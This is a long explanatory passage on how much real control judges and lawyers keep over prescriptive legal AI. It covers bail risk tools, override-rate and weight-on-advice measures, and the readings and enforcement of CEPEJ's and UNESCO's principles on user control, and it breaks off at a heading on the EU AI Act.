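# How far judges and lawyers can override the recommendations of legal AI systems

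## What prescriptive legal AI is and how control over it is measured

Courts, prosecutors and law firms use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks from searching case law to estimating whether a defendant will turn up for trial. The best-studied systems are risk assessment tools, statistical instruments that score a person's chance of missing court or being arrested again. American judges consult them on bail, sentencing and parole. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites a 2020 survey that found at least one criminal justice algorithm in every US state. Generative AI systems, mostly large language models, are newer in the courts. They can write summaries of the file, legal analyses and complete draft rulings.

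Some legal AI systems go beyond providing information and recommend an action, such as releasing a defendant, imposing a particular sentence or signing a draft. The person who receives the recommendation nearly always has the right to refuse it. Lawmakers and ethical codes, including the 2018 charter of the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), emphasize user control. But a formal right to refuse can have little effect in practice, and that effect is surprisingly hard to measure.

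### Four kinds of output

It helps to sort the output of legal AI by how much it leaves for the judge to decide.

| Output | Legal example | What remains for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | A database shows the sentences that courts passed in fifty similar burglary cases | Whether the cases are really comparable, and what follows from them |
| Predictive | A tool rates a defendant's risk of missing court as "moderate" | How much risk is acceptable, and what to do about it |
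| Prescriptive | A recommendation to release without money bail, a proposed sentence of 12 months, or a finished draft ruling | Whether to accept or override |
| Binding | A rule that releases every defendant below a set score | Nothing |

Albright uses a similar scale, which runs from no algorithm through predictions and recommendations to rules that dictate the outcome. Such binding rules exist mainly in simulations. In one of the best known, from 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut the jail population by 42% with no rise in crime. The estimate assumes that judges have no discretion. When judges make the final decision, the effect depends on how they use the algorithm's output.

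The categories are not sharply separated. A list of fifty past sentences that shows their average as 14 months looks much like a suggestion of 14 months. A draft ruling is prescriptive even if the vendor sells the tool as a writing aid, because the draft already contains an outcome.

A prescriptive output can come from a rule that an official applies to an existing score, or from a single model that both predicts outcomes and recommends an action. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes prescriptive AI that estimates the result of every available option and picks the best. Its example is lending, where results are measured in dollars. A court version would need a common unit for a month in jail and a missed hearing, and someone would have to choose it. A language model that drafts rulings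 may have no explicit rule or unit to inspect.

### How a score becomes a recommendation

The step from prediction to prescription is unusually easy to see in Kentucky because the state introduced the two at different times. From March 2011 to June 2013, its pretrial officers used one fixed checklist. An officer answered yes-or-no questions about the defendant, mostly about criminal history but also about such things as a verified local address, and added up the points. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then described the case to a judge over the phone, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. In June 2011, a new statute kept the checklist unchanged but added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk.

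The legislature's choice of 14 as the cut-off did not follow from the points themselves. Albright calculates that about 90% of cases fell below it, although judges had previously gone without money bail in only 32%. A cut-off of about 4 would have matched existing practice, and a cut-off of 2 would have pushed judges towards more money bail. A defendant with 8 points gets the lenient recommendation if the cut-off is 14, but not if it is 4 or 2, even though the prediction is the same.

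In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judging, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) argue that choosing the threshold for "high risk" in any risk tool is a normative decision that data cannot settle. If the threshold is low, courts will detain more people who would have behaved well, and if it is high, they will release more people who go on to miss court or commit a crime.

A little arithmetic shows what values a threshold contains. Let p be the chance that a released defendant misses court or reoffends, H the harm if that happens, and D the harm of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. Detention does less expected harm than release when

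p × H > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (D + H).

A threshold of 20% therefore suits someone who thinks a bad release is four times as harmful as a needless detention, while a threshold of 50% suits someone who thinks the two are equally harmful. People who weigh these harms differently can disagree about whom to detain even if they agree on every defendant's risk.

Judges also respond to the recommendation itself, apart from the prediction behind it. Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk level before June 2011, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80% of cases. Lenient decisions for defendants near the cut-off still rose by 30 to 40% under the statute, after an adjustment for cases in which judges had not used the levels before. The change should have been small if the recommendation only passed on a prediction. This evidence comes from one state, and the statute,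 about 150 pages long, included other reforms, such as new limits on arrests. Albright dropped the offenses that those limits affected, so the limits are unlikely to have biased the estimate much.

### Formal and effective control

Formal control is the legal right to refuse a recommendation, whether or not anyone uses it. A Kentucky judge, for example, could reject a recommendation by saying just "flight risk" to the officer on the phone. Effective control is the practical ability to notice a bad recommendation and refuse it without undue burden.

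Many writers on automated decisions worry about the gap between the two. *Liable, but Not in Control?*, an article on human agency in automated systems, uses the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people rubber-stamp the output. A presentation on the Council of Europe's website contrasts "meaningful" oversight, which improves the decisions, with a procedural formality or a symbolic gesture. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

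Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change the result, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive) and the intention to do the job properly. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so the same level of knowledge may be enough for one task but not for another. For a judge or lawyer, their analysis and related guidance can be summarised as five practical conditions.

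*Authority* requires that the refusal change what happens. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In a court, a "disagree" box on an online form would be a pseudo-option if the clerk's office issued the recommended order regardless.

*Information.* A judge has to know enough to recognize a mistake, including what the system leaves out. Kentucky's officers told judges the risk level but not the points, so defendants with 6 points and 13 points were both described as "moderate". Judges weren't given a probability for that label, so they knew only that the defendant ranked above the low-risk ones.

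Bail decisions often take minutes. A judge with a long list of cases may have full legal power to depart from the AI system's recommendation but no time to find a reason to do so.

Two psychological effects threaten an independent view of the case. Anchoring is the pull of a number or proposal seen first on the judgment that follows. According to Sterz and colleagues, a judge who sees a high risk score becomes more alert to anything in the file that fits a high risk. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to stop checking, when other available information points the other way. The two can occur separately. A prosecutor's sentencing demand can anchor a judge without any software, even if the judge reads the whole file carefully. Automation bias can occur without a number, as when a lawyer stops checking citations because the software has always got them right. Reliable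 systems make automation bias more likely, because it is reasonable to focus on other things when the output is usually correct.

*No undue penalty for departing.* The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, discussed human oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). According to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), operators should be able to act independently without fear of repercussions. Even a small penalty may discourage overrides. For example, people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand because they expect to have trouble explaining their decision.

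This last condition is the hardest to apply. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive. By their definition, a judge who expects bad press for departing from a recommendation still has a real option. They would look for the problem in the judge's intentions instead, though this makes little difference to the defendant. Not every burden on the judge is undue, however. Judges have to give reasons for many decisions whether or not they use software, and a duty to explain a departure may be no more than this ordinary requirement.

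Kentucky's judges had complete formal control, but the phone calls suggest that their effective control was more doubtful. This difference could not be seen from the statute alone. In a later checklist, the EDPS (2026) observes that the effectiveness of oversight depends heavily on design and practice. Wagner et al. (2025) suggest asking what options people have, what data they see, how much time they get, and what liability attaches to their decision.

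### Weight on advice

Inspecting working conditions is one approach. Another is to watch what people do with the advice. When the decision is a number, psychologists use a measure that appears in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) and many other experiments:

weight on advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

If a judge is inclined to impose 24 months, sees a recommendation of 12 and settles on 18, the judge has moved 6 months out of a possible 12, and the weight is (18 − 24) / (12 − 24) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the judge kept the initial figure, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted the recommendation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a weight of 0.5 results from averaging the initial figure and the recommendation.

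The measure separates influence from coincidence. Suppose two judges both see a recommendation of 12 months and both impose 13. Judged only by their final sentences, they seem equally deferential, but if one started at 24 months and the other had 13 in mind all along, their weights are 0.92 and 0.

However, the formula divides by zero if the recommendation matches the first judgment, and if the two are close, small changes can produce extreme values. For example, a judge who goes from 24 months to 20 after a recommendation of 23 scores 4. Researchers deal with this by trimming the data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, dropped every case where the recommendation and first judgment were less than five units apart and forced the remaining values into the range from 0 to 1. The weight on a human expert's advice came to 0.44 by this method and 0.55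 by a fitted statistical model. Raising negative values to 0 also means that a person who moves away from the advice counts the same as one who ignores it.

Averages can also mislead. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, participants changed their first answer in only about a third to a little over half of cases, depending on the task and who they were told the advice came from. An average weight of 0.5 among judges could mean that every judge moves halfway towards the recommendation, or that half adopt it and half ignore it. In the second situation, the system's influence on a defendant's case would depend on which judge heard it.

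The biggest limitation in practice is the need for a first judgment, made before the person sees the AI's recommendation. Experimenters can ask for one, but courts rarely do. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions involve no independent human judgment before the AI's recommendation. Asking for a first judgment may also change the behavior under study, since people can anchor on it.

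### Why the override rate proves little

Many legal decisions are a choice between two options, such as release or detain, or grant or refuse. For these decisions, the obvious measure of control is the override rate, the share of recommendations that the human does not follow. Researchers can often calculate it from court records without knowing what the person would have decided before seeing the recommendation. But the rate alone is not a reliable sign of whether people are exercising independent judgment or simply deferring to the system.

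A judge can override as many recommendations as a tool gets wrong and still make decisions less accurate. For example, a tool that is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases makes 200 errors. If a judge overrides 200 of its recommendations at random, about 160 of the overrides will reverse correct recommendations and only 40 will fix errors. That leaves about 800 − 160 + 40 = 680 correct decisions, so accuracy drops from 80% to 68%. If 120 of the 200 overrides fix errors instead, there are 800 − 80 + 120 = 840 correct decisions, and accuracy rises to 84%.

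| Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| 200, at random | 40 | 160 | 68% |
| 200, fairly well aimed | 120 | 80 | 84% |
| 200, perfectly aimed | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| 200, all misplaced | 0 | 200 | 60% |
| 40, perfectly aimed | 40 | 0 | 84% |

An override rate of 20% is thus compatible with anything from 60% to 100% accuracy.

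The general rule follows from the bookkeeping in Schoeffer and colleagues. The tool's accuracy consists of the correct recommendations that the judge follows plus the correct ones that the judge overrides. Final accuracy consists of the correct recommendations that the judge follows plus the wrong ones that the judge overrides. Subtract one from the other, and the change in accuracy equals wrong recommendations overridden minus correct recommendations overridden. If the judge overrides n recommendations and a share q of them were wrong, the number of correct decisions changes by

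q × n − (1 − q) × n = n × (2q − 1).

This is positive only when q is above one half, so overrides help only when more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. Otherwise they do harm or make no difference.

That standard is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as tools improve. When a tool is right 80% of the time, only 20% of random overrides would reject a wrong recommendation, so a judge must spot errors well enough to raise that share above 50%. When a tool is right 95% of the time, only 5% of random overrides would reject a wrong recommendation.

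The rule assumes that all errors are equally bad. A judge who overrides 100 recommendations to detain, and is right in 40 of them, spares 40 people a needless detention and releases 60 who then miss court or reoffend. These overrides cause more errors than they prevent, so they fail under the rule. But someone who thinks a needless detention is twice as bad as a bad release would count them as a success, by 80 to 60. The rule also assumes that there are only two options. When there are more, as with sentence length, a judge can replace one wrong answer with another.

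In the last row of the table, 40 well-aimed overrides produce the same 84% as 200 less accurate ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss that explain this. A judge who makes 40 perfect overrides loses accuracy by following the tool too often, which the paper calls reliance loss. The judge with 200 overrides departs from the tool about as often as it errs, but in the wrong cases. The paper calls this discrimination loss, where discrimination means telling good advice from bad. Its benchmark is a rational decision-maker with limited information, a less demanding standard than the perfect reviewer in the table, but the practical lesson is similar. Encouraging the first judge to depart more often might help, while the second needs better information about when the tool fails.

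A low override rate is also hard to interpret because it may reflect either agreement or deference. Suppose two judges each override 50 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 5%. The first privately disagrees with the tool in 60 cases and gives way in 10 of them, or 17%. The second disagrees in 400 and gives way in 350, or 88%. For this reason, Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation *given that* the human's own differs from it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that reliance can't be measured when the two recommendations match.

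Laboratory researchers have largely accepted this. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should. In 20 of them, participants made a decision before seeing the advice and another afterwards. Researchers can then count separately how often people abandon a correct first answer for bad advice and how often they keep a wrong one despite good advice. However, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so the findings may not apply to judges and lawyers.

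Researchers can estimate how often AI advice changes minds even when people make no first decision before seeing it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared people who received AI advice with a control group who judged the same cases without it, and inferred the rate from the difference. In court, however, one judge usually decides a case once. Researchers can compare similar groups of cases with and without a recommendation to learn how judges respond on average, but they cannot tell whether the judge gave way in a particular defendant's case.

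### Two obstacles to measurement

The calculations above assume that someone can eventually establish which recommendations were right. In criminal cases this is often impossible for half of the decisions. Courts can see whether a released defendant returns, but not what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes past bail decisions as censoring the outcomes that risk tools are supposed to predict.

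Court records do not show whether detained defendants would have appeared if released. In the 90,732 Pennsylvania cases that Steging and Zbiegień (2026) studied in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, only 0.01% of defendants held without bail failed to appear, typically because of something like an escape or a death. Steging and Zbiegień tried five ways of handling these missing outcomes when training a model: assuming that all detained defendants would have appeared, assuming that none would have, leaving them out, leaving them out while giving more weight to similar released defendants, and copying the outcomes of the most similar released defendants. Each method rests on an assumption that nobody can check. The choice of method changed the predictions, in some cases more than the choice of model did.

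Because of this gap, the share of overrides that correct real errors, which is the only number the 50% rule requires, can be observed directly only when judges override recommendations to detain. If a defendant released this way absconds, the mistake is visible. But when a judge overrides a recommendation to release and detains someone who would have come to every hearing, the mistake is never recorded.

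Economists and computer scientists have found a partial way around this. Where courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges are more lenient than others, researchers can use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to roughly estimate how the additional people detained by stricter judges would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach for bail. It doesn't work for defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved.

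The other obstacle is that a risk tool predicts one thing, while a judge may care about several. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of sentencing, where retribution and deterrence count alongside the risk of a new crime. Suppose a tool recommends probation for a man who is very unlikely to reoffend, but the judge sends him to prison because the crime was serious, and he never offends again. A researcher who scores the override against reoffending will record an error, even though the judge may have agreed with the prediction entirely. Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller in bail cases, where the law may confine judges to the risk of flight or rearrest, which is one reason so much of the good evidence on human and machine decisions comes from bail.

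Outside criminal risk assessment, there may be no later outcome to check a recommendation against. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the legal correctness of an opinion and the appropriateness of a damages award as intrinsically hard to measure. Two competent judges can read the same contract differently, and nothing that happens later will show which of them was right. Weight on advice can still be calculated for a damages award, because it needs only three numbers and no correct answer, but it measures how far the judge moved, not whether the judge should have moved. With a draft ruling, it is unclear what counts as an override. If a judge rewrites half the reasoning but keeps the result, a researcher has to decide whether to count the change in reasoning or the unchanged result.

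## The European demand for user control and against prescriptive systems

In December 2018, CEPEJ adopted five principles for AI in the courts. In the fifth, titled "under user control", CEPEJ calls on the people who design, buy and regulate these tools to "preclude a prescriptive approach" and to keep users informed and in control of their choices. The principle takes up one page of the *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018), and CEPEJ never defined "prescriptive".

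### What the fifth principle requires

The first clause requires AI tools to increase the user's autonomy and not restrict it, so a tool that leaves autonomy unchanged falls short. A search tool that finds comparable injury awards in minutes could meet this standard, because it gives a judge more cases to draw on. A tool that recommends a single figure seems less likely to meet it.

Under the next clause, legal professionals should be able at any moment to review the court decisions and data behind a result, and should "continue not to be necessarily bound by it" in light of the specific features of the case. This cautious wording ties the freedom to depart from a result to something particular about the case, such as a hand injury that ended a pianist's career. A judge who thinks a tool's general policy is wrong, as a Kentucky judge might have thought about the 14-point cut-off, has no such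 feature to cite. CEPEJ probably didn't mean to exclude that judge, since the charter's first principle separately protects judicial independence.

The user must also be told, in clear language, whether an AI tool's solutions are binding, what other options exist, and that they have a right to legal advice and access to a court. If AI has already processed the case, the user must be told this too and may object, so that a court hears the case directly under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. Under the last clause, there should be computer literacy programmes and debates that involve the legal professions.

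"User" therefore covers both the professional who works with the tool and the litigant whose case goes through it. Their interests can conflict. A judge who chooses to follow a recommendation remains in control, but the defendant has no say in that choice. A litigant who objects to AI processing may deprive a judge of a tool the judge wanted to use. The charter has no rule for such conflicts. It is also unclear how much an objection achieves, because it should move a litigant from an automated online procedure to a court, but the judge there may consult similar software.

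### Three readings of "prescriptive"

On the narrowest reading, a system is prescriptive only if its output binds the judge. The clause on professionals supports this reading, but a ban on binding outputs would change almost nothing in European courts. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), which covers 176 mostly European tools, notes that nobody has yet reported a fully automated decision process without human supervision.

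This reading also doesn't explain why users must be told whether a solution is binding if binding outputs are forbidden. Part of the reason may be online dispute resolution, where the parties can agree to let software settle a small claim. An appendix to the charter accepts that litigants may consent to a fully automated procedure, and adds that review by a state court should always be considered. An output could then bind litigants who agreed to it but never a judge. However, CEPEJ doesn't draw this distinction explicitly, and telling users that a result is binding does little to prevent binding results.

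A broader reading of "prescriptive", closer to its ordinary meaning, would forbid any output that names an outcome for a case. The study appended to the charter supports this reading in places. It defends compensation scales, which show what courts usually award for a given loss, by arguing that they describe a state of affairs and do not deliver "prescriptive information".

A ban on recommended outcomes would forbid Kentucky's recommendation against money bail, but not the risk levels that judges there heard before 2011. It would also forbid two tools listed in the 2026 report: a Bulgarian tool that drafts judicial acts, and Amica, an Australian platform that suggests to separating couples how to settle property and parenting.

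However, this reading would permit the tools that worried CEPEJ most, because they only predict. COMPAS, an American system, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and HART, which police in Durham, England, were testing in 2018, rates suspects as low, medium or high risk. CEPEJ put profiling individuals in criminal cases among the uses that call for "the most extreme reservations", mainly because of discrimination. The charter also expressly covers tools that help with drafting and decision-making, and it refers to the "solutions" they offer, which would be odd if no tool were allowed to offer one.

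The remaining possibility is that "prescriptive" describes the pressure on the judge, whatever the form of the output. The appended study warns that software could become "almost prescriptive" without having any legal force. On this view, a table of past awards is prescriptive if judges must explain every award outside the usual range, but not if they can freely ignore it. The ban would then apply to arrangements that penalise judges for departing from the output, rather than to any software in itself.

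| Tool | Ban on binding outputs | Ban on recommended outcomes | Ban on penalties for departing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that releases everyone below a set score | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, as nobody can depart |
| Kentucky's bail recommendation | Allowed | Forbidden | Doubtful, if the judge has to give even a two-word reason |
| COMPAS or HART risk score | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless judges must answer for ignoring it |
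| Bulgarian draft judicial act | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, if judges can discard it freely |
| Table of past compensation awards | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, if judges must justify leaving the range |

CEPEJ's stated reasons best support the ban on penalties, and at a minimum they support the ban on binding outputs. The ban on recommended outcomes fits the word "prescriptive" most naturally but has the least support in the rest of the charter.

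### Why CEPEJ objected

The appended study's main authors were Xavier Ronsin, first president of the Rennes Court of Appeal, and Vasileios Lampos, a computer scientist at University College London. Ronsin's court had tested "predictive" software, and Lampos had helped to build a model that classified 584 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

In spring 2017, the French Ministry of Justice arranged for the appeal courts in Rennes and Douai to test a commercial product for three months. The product analysed civil, employment and commercial rulings from all French appeal courts. It was meant to quantify the sums the two courts awarded and show where they differed from other courts in similar cases. The stated aim was to reduce excessive variation between rulings, in the name of equality before the law. Judges already had free access to the same rulings in an internal database, so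 the product added only the analysis.

The two courts, the ministry and the company discussed the results and jointly concluded that the version they had tested added nothing of value to the judges' work. Some results were "aberrant or inappropriate" because the software confused words that appeared in a judgment with the reasons for the decision. In a hypothetical case, severance awards might be higher in judgments that mention a company car, because senior staff tend to get both cars and larger awards. Software that treats the car as a reason for the award will overestimate what a junior salesman with a car should get.

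The trial is weaker evidence against prescriptive systems than its place in the study suggests. The study gives no error rate, and the product's faults came from a particular text-analysis method in 2017. Current language models handle legal text far better. If bad analysis were the only objection to prescriptive systems, better software would resolve it.

The study's other argument would apply even to accurate software. If a program shows what most courts do, that practice may become a norm, and judges may have to justify departing from it. French civil judges must decide according to the rules of law, and Ronsin and Lampos ask whether also requiring them to explain departures from a statistical trend would amount to removing them from office. The trend would become something like a source of law, although no legislature had passed it and a private company might have calculated it. It would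 also count every court's decisions equally, so a supreme court ruling that changes the law would start out as one decision against hundreds.

Such a norm can reinforce itself, which the study calls a "performative effect". Suppose that unaided judges award between €8,000 and €20,000 for a certain injury, with an average of €14,000. Software then shows them the average, and each moves halfway towards it (a weight on advice of 0.5). Awards now run from €11,000 to €17,000. An award of €18,000 for the same injury now falls outside the recorded range, although it would have been unremarkable a few years earlier.

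For this reason CEPEJ accepts scales, with precautions, but rejects a "quantity-based norm", an attempt to make judges follow the mass of other judges' decisions. The study also describes two pressures on judges to follow the trend. Where judicial independence is weak, the government might monitor judges who depart from it. And a judge who decides against a prediction takes on more responsibility if things go wrong, which matters most where judges face elections or disciplinary action. Ronsin and Lampos present these as plausible risks and offer no data on how often they occur.

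The study also proposes a way for users to control a system, which it calls a bold idea. Lampos's human rights model gave each group of words a weight, so that terms about detention conditions counted 11.7 towards finding a violation and terms about sentencing counted 17.4 against. Under the proposal, users would see such a list and could remove a false correlation or choose other terms. A judge could then test a prediction instead of only accepting or refusing it. The idea suits a model built from weighted words much better than a large language model, which has no comparably short list to edit.

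### From the charter to the courts

CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023) turns the charter into 29 questions for officials who buy or develop AI for courts. Five are listed under user control. They cover whether users get a clear notice that AI is in use, whether the system is likely to give wrong or misleading results, and what documentation, awareness materials and training exist. None covers whether a judge can refuse the output, how much work a refusal takes, or what happens to a judge who refuses often.

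CEPEJ was aware of this problem. The form's introduction lists "forced use of AI" as a risk, caused by how a system fits into the judicial process and by opt-outs that are missing or hard to reach. It also mentions the danger that judges will be encouraged not to question results. For some types of system, a question under another principle covers whether a human alternative exists and whether users must opt out to get it. But a court could answer all five control questions perfectly and still discipline judges for departing from a system's recommendations.

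The form's advice is mild for some failings. In a copy completed for GIADA 2, an Italian system for allocating and managing cases, the answer to whether users get a clear notice that AI is in use was "no". The printed advice for that answer is to add a notice before deployment. For some other failings, such as the lack of a clearly defined purpose, the advice is to reconsider deploying the system.

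CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) are much more specific. AI outputs "shall never be binding on judges", and their use must not be mandatory. Judges should be able to opt out of receiving suggestions. They do not have to give specific reasons for departing from a suggestion, and courts should remove any mechanism that obliges or pressures them to do so. Developers should not make persuasiveness a priority. These rules adopt the ban on binding outputs and most of the ban on penalties for departing from them. Judges must still give the ordinary reasons for their rulings.

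The guidelines do not ban recommended outcomes. In the last phase of a gradual rollout, generative AI may propose drafts that incorporate the relevant case law, as long as a human makes the decision and approves every output. CEPEJ limits this to highly standardised procedures and suggests pilots for cases such as payment orders, small claims and standard administrative fines, where all the evidence is in documents. In cases involving fundamental rights, minors or detention, AI should provide only technical support.

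Some of the provisions are difficult to reconcile. One paragraph calls for the system to activate without any action by the judge and for procedural law to determine its use in advance. Another forbids mandatory use. The two provisions are compatible if the system runs by default and judges can switch off its suggestions, but a judge then has to act to work without it. The guidelines also call for using only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Taken literally, this would probably rule out the large language models that the guidelines are about.

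CEPEJ limits AI to technical support in detention cases, but then recommends, as a safeguard, systems that "promote alternatives to imprisonment". The 2023 form likewise includes a question on whether a system used in decisions about liberty encourages release. A tool that promotes one outcome is prescriptive in the ordinary sense, and Kentucky's recommendation against money bail would fit that description. CEPEJ seems less worried about steering judges when the steering favours liberty. There is a respectable argument for this, since wrongful detention is a grave harm that court records rarely reveal, but it supports prescribing good outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with a principle that precludes prescription.

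Meanwhile, tools that support decisions are spreading. Of the 51 tools that CEPEJ added to its database in 2025, 33 fall under "decision support". This broad category includes summarising files and extracting facts as well as calculating scales for sentences and compensation, so the figure doesn't show how many tools recommend an outcome. In an October 2025 survey for the generative AI guidelines, 46% of 33 respondents from the Council of Europe's member states said their courts used generative AI. Summaries and editorial help were the most common uses, and no respondent mentioned using it to estimate legal outcomes numerically.

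The Bulgarian tool shows that a system can draft judicial acts and still leave a human in charge. It bases its drafts on mandatory case law and on rulings that appellate and cassation judges have selected. This answers the worry that statistics would outweigh the higher courts' rulings. But a trial judge who rejects a draft may be departing from precedents chosen by the judges who hear appeals, so rejecting it could feel riskier than rejecting an ordinary program's output.

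### UNESCO's guidelines

In London on 4 December 2025, UNESCO launched its own guidelines for courts, during the two-day meeting at which CEPEJ adopted its rules on generative AI. A 2023 UNESCO survey, cited by Fortune (2024), had shown the need for them. 44% of people working in justice systems already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training.

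The UNESCO guidelines set out 15 principles, with separate recommendations for judicial organisations and for individual judges. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* describes their main concerns as human oversight, auditability and ethical use, and CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* stresses that human judgement stays at the centre of decisions. CEPEJ's fifth principle differs in emphasis because it seeks to preclude prescription, which places requirements on the system and its setting as well as on the person who reviews the output. A requirement for oversight applies to the reviewer, so a recommended sentence can satisfy it if the review is good enough. In practice the two bodies have moved closer, because CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines also accept proposed drafts under human review.

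UNESCO's guidelines cover AI systems in general and are meant for courts worldwide, including those outside the European human rights system. UNESCO intends them as a benchmark for national and regional standards.

### The arguments for and against

The main argument for user control is judicial independence. A judge has to be free from pressure by the government, the parties and other judges, and CEPEJ extends this to "technological coercion". The concern extends beyond Europe. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, who reported that judges fear AI could subvert the right to a trial by a human judge. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply fully with human rights law, according to a report on AI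 in judicial systems by the United Nations (2025). That test depends on a system's effect on rights, so it could forbid a discriminatory risk score that prescribes no decision and allow a harmless draft order that prescribes one.

The other argument is about individual justice. Ronsin and Lampos object that a risk tool lets the past behaviour of a group determine how one person is treated. They describe a judge who releases a woman despite her risk of reoffending because her children need her. They concede that an algorithm might estimate the risk more accurately, but argue that it would not weigh the children's needs against that risk. The example is a persuasive reason to let judges depart from the recommendation, but a weaker one for withholding it, since this judge could read it, agree with the risk estimate and still release her.

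Critics of wide judicial discretion begin with its effect on litigants. If two people with the same injury get €10,000 and €20,000 because they drew different judges, that discretion has cost someone €10,000. The French ministry had such differences in mind when it arranged the 2017 trial. The Bulgarian tool and a Ukrainian database of Supreme Court positions in CEPEJ's collection are also partly meant to reduce inconsistency. According to the appended study, supporters of prediction also argue that algorithms make justice more accurate and transparent. The bail simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues supports limiting discretion too, because its gains came from taking the decision away from judges.

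Much of the disagreement is about why judges differ. Pushing them towards the average removes an injustice if awards vary because some judges are more generous than others, but it destroys information if awards vary because the cases do. Ronsin and Lampos stress that cases differ. Higher awards in one region may reflect the region rather than its judges, and a court next to a large detention centre sees different deportation cases from a court that hears them occasionally. These examples show that raw comparisons can mislead, but not that judges treat similar cases alike.

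The accuracy objection also depends on empirical evidence. If a tool is more accurate than the judge, a rule that protects every departure from its recommendations also protects the mistaken ones. CEPEJ wrote in 2026 that AI reportedly makes legal work faster, but that there was no evidence so far that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

CEPEJ's compromise lets judges see the pattern of decisions without requiring special justification for departing from it. This seems right for compensation, where a scale can show a judge the full spread of awards and whether a planned figure is unusual. The compromise gives up some consistency, because an idiosyncratic judge can ignore the scale and give only the usual reasons for the ruling.

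### How far the demand can be enforced

When CEPEJ adopted the charter, the Council of Europe announced that compliance "must be ensured", but the charter contains no means of ensuring it. It describes regular reviews and explanations from anyone who does not apply a principle as "desirable", and suggests that independent authorities could periodically assess compliance. Its checklist is for self-evaluation and is explicitly not a certification.

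Lupo (2022), in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the charter's principles with a sample of 108 ethical documents on AI from many fields. Almost 70% of the documents called for assessing whether AI systems comply, and 54% addressed who is responsible when a system fails. The charter's five principles cover neither topic, although its annexed checklist partly covers the first. Lupo also discusses the complaint that "ethics has no teeth" and can even help companies avoid regulation. However, ethical documents are quicker to write than statutes and can prepare the ground for them.

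The fifth principle can acquire legal force in several ways. It draws on the European Convention on Human Rights, which, unlike the charter, binds states, so a litigant whose judge had no real freedom to refuse a recommendation could complain of an unfair trial without relying on the charter. A ministry can also apply the principle when it buys systems. The 2023 form allows courts to have bidders complete it and to treat the answers as an accountability requirement. National courts can write similar principles into their own rules, as Paraguay's Supreme Court did with UNESCO's support. According to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*, the court's regulation limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes. Within the EU, the AI Act will add binding duties for high-risk court systems from December 2027.

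These routes work better for some parts of the demand than for others. An auditor can tell whether an output is binding by reading the procedural rules and the software's specification, and can check a contract for an opt-out. Pressure on judges is much harder to detect. If a court president asks a judge over lunch why her awards are so far from the average, there is no record of it. Formal records are mostly missing too because, as CEPEJ found in 2026, countries have not yet set up systematic ways to collect data on what AI applications do in their courts.

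## How laws and courts decide whether a human made the decision

CEPEJ cannot enforce its charter, but legislatures and courts have made their own rules about who decides. Nearly all of these rules let judges use AI but forbid it to make the decision. A judge who signs every recommendation without reading it can appear to comply, so the rules' effect depends largely on whether anyone can tell that judge from one who studied the file and agreed.

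### Oversight under the EU AI Act

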